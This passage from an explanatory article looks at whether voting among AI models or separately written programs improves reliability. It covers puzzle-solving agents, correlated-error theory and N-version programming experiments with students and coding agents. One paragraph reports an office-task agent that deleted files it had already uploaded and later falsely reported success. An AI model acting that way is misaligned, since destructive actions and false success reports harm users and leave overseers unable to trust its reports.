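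Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in the puzzle Checkers Jumping. The puzzle is a row of cells with *n* red checkers on the left, *n* blue ones on the right and an empty cell between them. The player swaps the two groups by sliding checkers forward or jumping them over the other colour, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As with MAKER, the prompt supplied the strategy and each call made one move. They compared single samples, a vote won by a lead of three, and their own method, LEAD.

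| Model | Checkers of each colour | Moves | Single samples | Vote with a lead of three | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
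| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Voting often helped a great deal, but task length does not explain when it failed. GPT-5.2 with voting solved every 224-move puzzle, no 255-move puzzle and nearly every 288-move puzzle. At most steps the models almost never erred, but at a few, including some in the 255-move puzzle, they were wrong more than half the time. By contrast, on the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate did not exceed 8% at any step.

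The models usually chose a correct move but then wrote down the resulting board incorrectly. On the hardest steps, o4-mini tended to omit one red checker from a long block of identical ones, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. This mistake is harder to make in the Towers of Hanoi because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, which might fix errors that no number of extra votes could, but they have not tested it.

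They also doubt that discarding suspect responses would solve the problem, since a wrong answer can come in a response that looks normal. They did not test this part of MAKER, so it is unclear how much it would have helped.

LEAD gives the model slightly more context. It first samples the next move several times and accepts it if all the samples agree. If they disagree, it asks for the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. It discards sequences that contradict moves already made, then counts the remaining sequences' votes for the current move until one answer leads by three.

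This works because a step that is hard from one starting point can be easy from another. GPT-5.2 got its hardest step in the 255-move puzzle right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. Using different starting points made the errors among the voting samples less alike.

The improvement takes many more tokens. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million with the ordinary vote. LEAD can also fail when all the first samples agree on a wrong move. To avoid this on the 323-move puzzle, Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first samples to 70, which took 21 times as many tokens as the ordinary vote. LEAD did worse than the ordinary vote with a third model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, and 14 checkers of each colour,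 solving 84% of the puzzles while the ordinary vote solved them all.

### Less tidy tasks

Both puzzles came with a strategy and were already divided into steps. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program can also solve the Towers of Hanoi. They chose it to test whether models can carry out a plan, separately from whether they can think of one. The vote did not check the strategy, so the members would have followed a wrong one too.

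In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let the model divide the task itself. GPT-4.1-mini multiplied pairs of large numbers by repeatedly splitting the problem in two, with votes on how to split it, on the partial answers and on how to combine them. With more votes, the success rate reached 100% for five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit numbers. The experiment lacked one of the puzzle's advantages, which was that the steps were set in advance, but multiplication still has a single right answer that is easy to compare.

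Agents that use websites and other software face a harder task, because several next actions may be reasonable and the most popular one may be wrong. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) compared a majority vote among five proposed actions at each step with an *arbiter*, another model call that reads the proposals and reasons about which to take. On one set of web tasks, the arbiter raised the success rate from 20.2% to 27.4%. On another it made almost no difference, with 42.8% against 42.4%. A vote among ten arbiters did better on both sets, at 30.7% and 44.6%, but twenty arbiters did worse than ten.

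*Bel* (2026) reports a similar limit for agents that work through a screen. Across six test sets, majority voting gained little from additional samples. In the failures the paper examines, voting kept the action the model already preferred. That action sounded sensible when described in words, and only the screen showed it was wrong. Bel's own method, in which a second model scores the candidate actions, kept improving up to eight samples.

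*OS-Marathon* (2026) tested agents on long, repetitive office work and found that splitting the work into subtasks, each handled in a separate call, made results worse. In one run, the agent finished four subtasks correctly, but on the fifth it deleted receipts it had already uploaded, looked for them in the wrong folder and gave up. In the next call, the agent started from the damaged state, misread its instructions and reported success. The experiment didn't use voting, which might have prevented the deletion. But after the deletion, every agent voting on a later step would have started from the same damaged files.

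The result depends on how well the way the task is divided suits the work. *AutoMOOSE* (2026) gave separate agents fixed stages of a physics simulation, including checks and recovery from errors. The system produced valid input for all eight test tasks every time, while the best single model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged five of the eight. The system did not use voting, so careful division and checking can improve reliability without it.

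Because MAKER hides earlier steps, its voting members also can't use them to notice that an earlier vote accepted a wrong state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of failed agent runs, found that errors typically entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and were mostly wrong decisions or invented facts about the state of the task. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure occurred. The agents ignored it in 88% of those cases, so keeping the history makes it possible to catch such errors but doesn't ensure that agents will.

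Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), at the software company Lyzr, make the boldest claim for ordinary business tasks in *The Six Sigma Agent*. They divide work such as processing financial documents into small actions, send each action to several models, group similar answers and choose the answer from the largest group. They report 3.4 errors per million actions and a 14,700-fold improvement in reliability. Their analysis assumes that each action has one correct output, that models err less than half the time, and that the models' errors are independent and rarely agree. They justify independence by using different random seeds, but changing the seed doesn't help with questions that a model usually gets wrong. The 14,700-fold figure also matches the 5% error rate in their worked example divided by 3.4 in a million. Establishing an error rate that low with 95% confidence would require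 checking nearly 900,000 actions and finding no mistakes.

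## Why do separate systems fail on the same inputs, and what does it cost?

Panel members are more likely to make different mistakes if they are different models than if they are one model run with different random seeds. But even models from separate companies can make *correlated* errors, meaning they fail on the same inputs more often than they would if their errors were independent. Voting cannot remove an error that most members share, so a small amount of overlap can account for most of the panel's remaining mistakes.

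### Where shared errors come from

Separate systems can fail on the same input because some inputs are hard for all of them. For example, a contract with several nested exceptions is easy to misread, and two models may misread it in different ways.

Instructions can also be ambiguous. If an operator asks a panel which accounts are inactive, every member may interpret "inactive" as 30 days without a login when the operator meant a year. The panel would then agree on a wrong answer even though no member reasoned badly.

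Other shared errors come from how developers build models. A false claim repeated on many websites can enter every developer's training data. Models with the same architecture can share weaknesses, such as trouble counting the letters in a word because they process text in longer fragments. The members may also depend on the same component or source, such as a search tool or an outdated document.

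*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) gives an example from a medical test. The models had to say whether axonal transport, the movement of material along a nerve fibre, runs in both directions. It does. A panel of the strongest models, with an average accuracy of 81%, got this wrong because almost all the GPT models made the same mistake. A panel of models from four developers, with an average accuracy of 72%, got it right by three votes to one.

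Engineers call it a *common-mode failure* when one cause makes several members fail at once. Shared difficulty is different because it only makes each member more likely to fail. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) uses the example of an emergency cooling system with two pumps, either of which is enough. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably stressful, so the other is more likely than usual to fail, but it may still start. If both pumps have a design fault that always stops them in those conditions, the second pump adds no protection. When such a fault stops both pumps on 10% of demands, the system fails 10% of the time, compared with 1% if each pump failed independently at that rate.

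Adding members to a panel helps when they make errors independently, but not when their errors share a cause. If each member has a separate 30% chance of misreading a difficult contract, a larger panel is more likely to read it correctly. If all the members receive a contract with a page missing, a larger panel will make the same mistake, and the operator has to find the page.

### How a small overlap limits the vote

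Suppose three members each err on 5% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, a majority vote errs on 0.73%. Now suppose that 1% of the questions fool all three, and that their errors on the rest are independent. Each member still errs on 5% overall, so its error rate on the other 99% of questions is 0.04/0.99, or 4.04%. The vote is wrong on every question that fools all three and on about 0.48% of the others, which gives

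0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0048 = 0.0147, or about 1.5%.

| Members, each with a 5% error rate | Vote's error rate if errors are independent | Vote's error rate if 1% of questions fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 1.47% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.06% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 1.001% |
| No limit | 0% | 1% |

A fifth of each member's errors are shared by all members, but these shared errors make up two thirds of the errors left after a three-member vote and almost all of those left after a nine-member vote. Adding members cannot bring the error rate below 1%, the rate at which the shared errors occur.

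Reliability engineers call this proportion the *β-factor*, the probability that when one component fails, the others have also failed from a common cause. Littlewood cites a 1981 report by Bourne, Edwards and colleagues, in which it ranged from 0.07 to 0.4 in the available data. They considered a system that needs at least two of its three components to work and must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If failures were independent, the system could meet this target with each component failing on up to 1.8% of demands. With a realistic allowance for common causes, the limit falls to about 0.5%.

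Littlewood also questions whether the β-factor stays the same as components improve, since better testing might remove mainly the separate faults. In the example above, if each member's error rate falls from 5% to 3% but the shared 1% remains, the error rate of a vote among three falls only from 1.47% to 1.12%. Correcting the shared errors instead would lower it to about 0.5%.

### Separate work on problems of unequal difficulty

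Members can fail together even when they share no fault. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* for several programs written separately to the same specification, with a perfect vote on their outputs.

Imagine all the programmers who could do the job. Let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose program would fail on input *x*, which is a measure of how difficult that input is. If two programmers are picked at random and work separately, both programs fail on *x* with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives the overall probability that both fail:

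E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E is the average over inputs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The first term on the right is the probability that both programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, so on average separately written programs fail together at least as often as independent ones would. The two probabilities are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

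If one program fails on an input, that is evidence the input is hard, so a second program is more likely to fail on it too. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) illustrates the size of this effect with an invented example that has five possible inputs. One input makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. The other four are rare, and a randomly chosen program fails on them with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.7. Overall, a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time. They actually do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. When the first program fails, the second has a 64% chance of failing too.

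A low failure rate is therefore not evidence that systems fail independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, 98.98% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes at most 10% of programs to fail. A single program fails about twice in 10,000 uses. Reducing that to less than once in a billion takes a vote among 17 programs, but five would be enough if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee chose these figures for illustration because they had little data on how difficult real inputs are. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 separately written programs soon confirmed that real programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

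In the 17-program example, voting can reduce the failure rate as far as the designer likes, because most programs get any given input right. As a panel grows, its failure rate approaches the share of inputs on which more than half of the programs fail, plus half the share on which exactly half fail. If there are no inputs on which more than half fail, a vote is on average at least as reliable as a single program. If there are some, adding programs can eventually make the system worse, just as drawing more samples from a single language model can. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, seven programs were the best number.

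The same mathematics applies to AI models if θ(x) is the proportion of a population of models that fail on *x*. Littlewood and colleagues note that θ is nearly impossible to estimate for a new software project, because doing so would require many separately written programs. Estimating θ should be easier for language models, because a researcher can put the same question to dozens of them. But the formula gives an average over all possible pairs, so a particular pair may fail together much more or less often than that.

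### Pairing methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every programmer comes from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens when the designer makes the teams use different methods. If inputs have difficulty θ_A for method A and θ_B for method B, one program of each type will fail together with probability

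E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. If inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, it is negative, and the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose half of all inputs are long documents and half are tables, and programs fail independently of each other within each group. Method A fails on 9% of the documents and 1% of the tables, and method B does the reverse, so each fails on 5% overall. Two programs made with method A both fail on 0.41% of inputs, compared with 0.25% if their failures were independent across all inputs. A program made with method A and one made with method B both fail on only 0.09%.

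Mixing methods has some advantage even if the covariance is positive. Because (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair. But if method B is much less reliable than method A, an A–A pair can still be the best choice.

A negative covariance is probably hard to achieve with two language models, because a question that confuses one often confuses the other. A language model and a conventional program that checks fixed rules may be a better combination.

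These formulas apply to pairs in which one working member is enough. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix of methods in a two-out-of-three vote without constraints that nobody can verify in practice. If two members use the same method and the third uses a different one, the first two can outvote the third whenever they fail together.

### The effective number of votes

A single figure for the overlap can show how much a panel loses. Suppose each member errs with probability *e*, and let φ be the correlation between any two members' errors:

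φ = (P(both err) − e²) / (e(1 − e)).

φ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the members always fail together. In the earlier example, where 1% of questions cause every member to err, two members both err on 1.16% of questions and φ is 0.19.

Consider the fraction of a panel's *k* votes that are wrong. Each vote has variance e(1 − e), and each pair of different votes has covariance φe(1 − e). There are *k* votes and k(k − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of the fraction is

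e(1 − e) × (k + k(k − 1)φ) / k² = e(1 − e) × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k.

For *n* independent members, it would be e(1 − e)/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

| Correlation φ | 3 members | 10 members | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

As *k* grows, the effective number approaches 1/φ. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand members provide less information, by this measure, than two independent ones.

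The formula helps judge whether another member is worth adding, but it can't predict how often the vote will be wrong. It matches the variance of the vote count, but the outcome depends on how often more than half the votes are wrong. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could describe something that varies from input to input. The three panels below show why. In each, every member errs on 10% of inputs and φ is 0.2.

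| How errors fall in the panel | Error rate of a vote among 3 | Error rate with no limit on members |
|---|---|---|
| Each member has a 28% chance of error on 36% of inputs, and never errs on the rest | 6.8% | 0% |
| 2.2% of inputs fool every member, and each has an 8% chance of error on the rest | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| Each member has a 60% chance of error on 6.7% of inputs, and a 6.4% chance on the rest | 5.4% | 6.7% |

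With three members, the panel with a shared cause does best. With very many members, the panel that faces only moderate difficulty does best, and the panel with a 60% chance of error on some inputs does worse than a panel of three. Nobody could predict these results from the average correlation alone.

### An error floor for language models

Turkmen and colleagues calculate the lowest error rate that voting can reach if difficulty varies in a particular, smooth way. In their model, each member gets a hidden score on each question and errs if the score is too low. Part of the score is common to all the members and reflects how easy the question is. The rest is specific to the member. For member *j*, the score is

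Z_j = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ_j,

where *U* is the common part, ξ_j is the member's own part, and both follow the standard bell curve. The number ρ is called the *latent correlation*, because it is the correlation between the members' hidden scores.

Let Φ(z) be the probability that a value drawn from the bell curve is below *z*, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. A member errs when its score is below Φ⁻¹(ε), which gives it an overall error rate of ε. Once *U* is fixed, the members err independently, so an endless panel is wrong exactly when each member's chance of error is above one half. This happens when *U* is below Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ, so the error rate of the endless panel is

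Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ).

For members with a 10% error rate and a latent correlation of 0.5, the error floor is Φ(−1.28/0.707), or about 3.5%. The floor falls to 0.2% at a latent correlation of 0.2 and rises to 7.6% at 0.8. If true and false answers are equally common and the members are equally accurate and equally correlated, no other way of combining their answers can do better than majority voting.

The latent correlation differs from φ. At a 10% error rate, a latent correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a φ of only about 0.25. Under the effective-votes formula, an infinitely large panel with this correlation would be equivalent to four independent members, but the panel's error rate is 3.5%, higher than the 2.8% for three independent members.

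To see whether real models fit this pattern, Turkmen and colleagues turned 4,183 medical exam questions into 8,366 true-or-false questions and put them to 12 language models from 2024 and 2025. The average latent correlation between models was 0.55, with roughly 0.7 to 0.8 within a family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. They had fitted their statistical model only to individual error rates and pairs of language models, but the errors it simulated closely matched how often any given number of language models failed together.

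The best of the 12 models, GPT-5-chat, erred on 16.9% of the questions in one run. Combining the five most accurate models gave an average error rate of 17.0%, so adding the other four made practically no difference. Turkmen and colleagues' method adds whichever model contributes the most new information about the correct answer, given the models already chosen. With five models, its error rate was slightly lower, at 16.3%. In one run, these five came from four developers and were all at least 72.9% accurate. Another method, which penalised similar answers more crudely, selected some models with only about 66% accuracy. Its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%, so choosing weak models because they were different did not help.

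The gains are small partly because voting can't reduce the error rate very far. For equally good members with a 25% error rate, roughly the middle of the range for these models, a latent correlation of 0.55 gives a floor of 18%, however many members vote. The models had to answer in one word without reasoning, so their error rates would probably be lower in normal use, and reasoning might change the correlations too.

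Adding still more models raised the measured error rate, but this isn't good evidence that large panels are worse. Turkmen and colleagues used past questions to learn which answer was more likely after each pattern of votes, rather than simply counting votes. With 12 models there are 4,096 possible patterns, and many were too rare to learn from.

Even highly accurate models made correlated errors. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the models were right 91% to 96% of the time, but their average latent correlation was 0.90. At that correlation, the formula gives a majority vote an error floor of 4.1% when each member has a 5% error rate. A few ambiguous reviews that mislead every model could produce this correlation, though the experiment did not establish the cause.

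The floor formula applies to yes-or-no questions whose difficulty varies smoothly. It does not cover a false document that every member trusts, which can create a group of questions that every member is sure to get wrong and that the fitted correlation does not predict. It also does not cover questions with many possible answers, where wrong votes can be split among several answers.

### The worst that correlation can do

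A majority vote can be less accurate than its members, but its error rate can never exceed twice their average error rate, however their errors are correlated. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the members are wrong, so their average error rate is at least half of the vote's. *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026) presents this as the first-order bound for majority votes.

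A majority vote of three members can err at most one and a half times as often as the average member, because at least two of the three must be wrong for the vote to be wrong. Suppose each pair fails together on a different 5% of inputs while the third member is right. Each member belongs to two pairs, so it errs on 10% of inputs, but the vote errs on 15%. The correlation between any two members' errors is 0.44. If all three instead failed on the same 10% of inputs, the correlation would be 1, but the vote would err on only 10%.

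This arrangement is unlikely to arise by chance, but the bound is too loose to justify using a panel. If each member errs on 5% of inputs, the bound guarantees only that the vote errs on no more than 10%. To show that the vote is better than a single member, a developer has to measure how often the members fail together.

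## Do programs written separately fail separately?

Eckhardt and Lee's formula implies that separately written programs fail together more often than independent ones unless every input is equally hard. It doesn't specify how much more often this happens in practice. Software engineers have measured this through *N-version programming*, in which several teams write a program to the same specification without consulting each other, and a system runs all the versions and votes on their outputs. AI coding agents can now write the versions cheaply, so researchers have been able to repeat the best-known experiment with language models in place of programmers.

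Both the human-written programs and the AI-written ones failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Voting still made them more reliable, mostly by removing mistakes that few programs shared. It did little to correct one mistake that more than a third of the AI-written programs made.

### The hope behind N-version programming

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced N-version programming in 1977 as a software counterpart to triple modular redundancy. Tripling a circuit protects against a broken part, but three copies of one program contain the same bugs. They hoped that programs written by separate teams would contain different mistakes, which a vote could remove.

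Supporters also expected to save money. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the argument that developers could spend less on testing because each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. One proposal was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

Some safety systems ran two programs side by side. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Swedish railway signals around Gothenburg turned red when two programs disagreed. Neither arrangement can catch an error that both programs make.

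### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson asked students in advanced computing classes to write part of a simplified anti-missile system in Pascal. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a complete version of the program. They received 15 worked examples and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

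Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson generated different tests for each program, because a shared set could have filtered out the same faults from all of them. They ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with a reference program's. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 yes-or-no outputs differed from the reference.

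Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some programs written 3,000 miles apart still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program that failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 overall failed on all of them.

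About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student tested for only one of these angles. The omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

However, programs with the same fault do not always fail on the same inputs, and for a vote, the overlap between failing inputs matters more than the similarity of the faults. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the specification required. This fault made each program fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail together only eight times.

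### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students published a series of criticisms, calling the programming casual, the task too small and the testing inadequate. They also pointed to a later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which followed stricter rules and found few identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that reported failure rates. The later UCLA study counted identical faults but did not test whether failures coincided. Its specification was also 64 pages long, compared with six for Knight and Leveson's, and dictated many of the algorithms, so the programs had less room to differ.

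The strongest support for Knight and Leveson comes from a separate NASA experiment, in which four universities produced 20 programs. The team, which included John Kelly, one of Knight and Leveson's critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Neither experiment settles how professional programmers would do on a large system. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one application they had tested, and did not claim that N-version programming never works.

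Knight and Leveson and their critics also disagreed about what counts as a failed vote. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most of the programs were wrong. Mark Joseph, one of the critics, objected that a wrong result can win only if the programs make similar errors. Otherwise there is no majority and the system returns nothing. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has also failed if it gives no output when one is needed. Returning nothing is unsafe when an interceptor has to launch in time, though a railway signal can safely turn red if it gets no result.

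### Hatton's case for voting without independence

In 1997, the software engineer Les Hatton argued that voting could be worth the cost even if failures were correlated. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini set out his reasoning in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000). A developer with a fixed budget can pay for three programs of ordinary quality or one excellent program. If a vote among the three ordinary programs fails, say, one tenth as often as each program alone, the excellent program is the better purchase only if it is more than ten times as reliable as an ordinary one.

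Results from the 27 student programs support this argument. Averaged over every possible group of three, a majority vote failed on 37 inputs in a million, 19 times fewer than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one in a million. Correlation therefore removed most of the possible gain, but the remaining gain was still large. It depended partly on one very poor program, which caused about half of all the failures. Without that program, voting reduces failures by a factor of 11.

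Littlewood and colleagues dispute Hatton's further claim that the gain from voting grows as programs become more reliable. In the NASA experiment, testers ran the programs under six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. Voting reduced failures only by a factor of 2 in the condition where the programs were most reliable, but by factors of 12 and 64 in the two conditions where they were least reliable. A developer therefore has to measure the gain on the specific programs.

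Eight of the 27 student programs failed less often on their own than the average group of three did by majority vote. But a developer could have picked one of those eight only by luck, because all 27 had passed their acceptance tests.

### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems. They kept the original specification, the 15 examples, the 200 acceptance tests and the million random inputs, but wrote a new reference program. They used 23 models through five coding tools: Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. Each model wrote one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 programs.

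Of these, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Twelve of the other 21 did not produce the required program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong output.

| Result on a million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the average program | about 700 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
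| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Failures of the average majority of three | 37 | 131 |

The coding agents' smaller excess over independence, 3.7 times compared with ten, is misleading because one very unreliable program raises the number of coincidences expected by chance. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, two or more failed on 419 inputs, when about three such inputs would be expected if failures were independent.

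The last row is more surprising. The average AI-written program failed less often than the average student program, but a vote among three AI-written programs failed more than three times as often as a vote among three student programs. When student programs failed together, usually only two, three or four of the 27 were involved, so a random group of three rarely included two of them. The AI-written programs failed together on fewer inputs, but many more of them failed at once.

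The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different random inputs and reference programs. Ron and colleagues also ran each combination only once, so another run could change the exact counts.

### One geometry mistake across tools and languages

Most of the shared failures came from two of the 15 conditions, numbers 9 and 14, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs instead used the *circumcircle*, the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are the same if no angle of the triangle is larger than 90 degrees. If one angle is larger than that, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle is larger.

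The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) almost form a line. They fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three, has a radius of 13. A program that uses the circumcircle to test whether they fit inside a circle of radius 6 will give the wrong result.

The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from different coding tools. It was in the method, so writing the program in Rust instead of Pascal would not correct it. Eighty-seven pairs of programs made with different tools failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 81 pairs written in different languages.

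Acceptance testing was unlikely to catch it either. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. Finding the fault with 95% probability would take about 7,150 random tests, though a tester who thought to try flat triangles could find it much sooner.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of failures better than it fits the circumcircle errors. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the angle on the other side of a corner instead of the interior angle, and the specification did not clearly rule this out. As with the students' cosines, the two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can differ at limited precision. The programmers who used the circumcircle misunderstood the geometry, since that circle does not determine whether the points fit. Clearer wording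 that named the smallest enclosing circle might still prevent the mistake.

### What the vote removed and what it left

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote, and 68% of the groups had no failures, compared with 56% of the single programs. They conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy.

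The average hides two very different effects. The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. The figures below separate those inputs from the rest.

| Average failures per million inputs | One program | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| On the 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
| On all other inputs | 230 | about 0.03 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed nearly all failures outside the shared inputs, but only a sixth of those on the shared inputs. A random group of three has a 31% chance of including at least two of the 18 programs, and any such group fails on all 419 shared inputs. This is why groups with any failures averaged about 416 each.

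Most of the reported improvement came from outvoting a single bad program, which accounted for 10,469 of about 18,600 failures. Without that program, voting reduces the average number of failures from 173 to 123, or by 29% instead of 66%.

Protecting against one bad program is still valuable when nobody knows which program is bad. The worst program failed on about 1% of inputs and had a 12% chance of passing the acceptance tests, so a developer who commissioned only one program could have ended up with it. No group of three failed on more than 419 inputs.

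Larger panels would reduce the shared failures, but slowly. The chance that most members have the circumcircle fault falls from 31% with three programs to 27% with five and 19% with nine. A vote among all 48 programs would get these inputs right, 30 to 18.

### Copies of one model and mixtures of models

A single specification with one dominant mistake may not be typical. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 programming contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt style. The comparison excluded programs that failed any of three basic tests, about 41% of the total.

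Nogueira and colleagues measured how much of the possible benefit a vote achieved. If *R* is the average reliability of the members, *V* that of the vote and *I* the reliability the vote would have if failures were independent, the fraction achieved is

(V − R) / (I − R).

For example, if the members average 80%, independence would give 90% and the vote reaches 84%, it achieves 0.4 of the possible gain.

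| Members of the panel | Fraction achieved, three programs | Fraction achieved, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most, and changing the prompt style helped very little. Even mixed panels achieved less than half of the possible gain, and using five programs instead of three hardly changed this. The overlap in failures was also greater on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, where 72% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected, compared with 66% on ordinary inputs.

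Some of this shortfall arises because some tests are harder than others, while the calculation for independent failures treats them all as equally hard. Someone relying on the vote still gets less protection from errors than that calculation predicts.

The results depended heavily on which models were combined. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures, and mixtures of the two achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. With five programs, one pair of weak models did worse than the two models did individually on average.

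Average reliability rose only slightly in absolute terms, from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. These levels are hard to reconcile with the study's count, in which about 68% of admitted programs were fully correct, so the comparison between kinds of panel is more informative than the levels.

Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall quantities such as the grid's size, although the task depended on how values were arranged in the grid. Voting can still help because the programs fail on different inputs, but a new input could expose the shared fault in most of them at once.

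Contest problems have precise specifications and one correct behaviour, so larger and vaguer tasks may produce more shared errors. But the study left out the largest models of its time, and the failures of its stronger models were less alike than those of its weaker ones. So the results may not carry over to newer systems.

No mixture of models was more reliable than the best model alone. GPT-OSS scored 0.98 by itself, and the best mixture, which combined it with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97. Similarly, in Ron and colleagues' results, all 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex tool were free of failures, so any three of them would have done better than the average mixed group. But identifying those programs required a million tests against a reference program, and a developer with a trusted reference program would have little need for a vote.

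## How often do different language models make the same mistake, and can the loss be recovered?

Different language models often make the same mistake, even when different companies built them. When two models both miss a multiple-choice question, they tend to pick the same wrong option, and in one experiment nine models carried about as much information as two independent ones. A majority vote is still usually more accurate than the average model in the group, but often less accurate than the best one. Some voting rules that account for shared errors beat a plain majority by several percentage points. The clearest gains over the best model came from a rule trained on questions whose correct answers the developer already had.

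### Agreement on the same wrong answer

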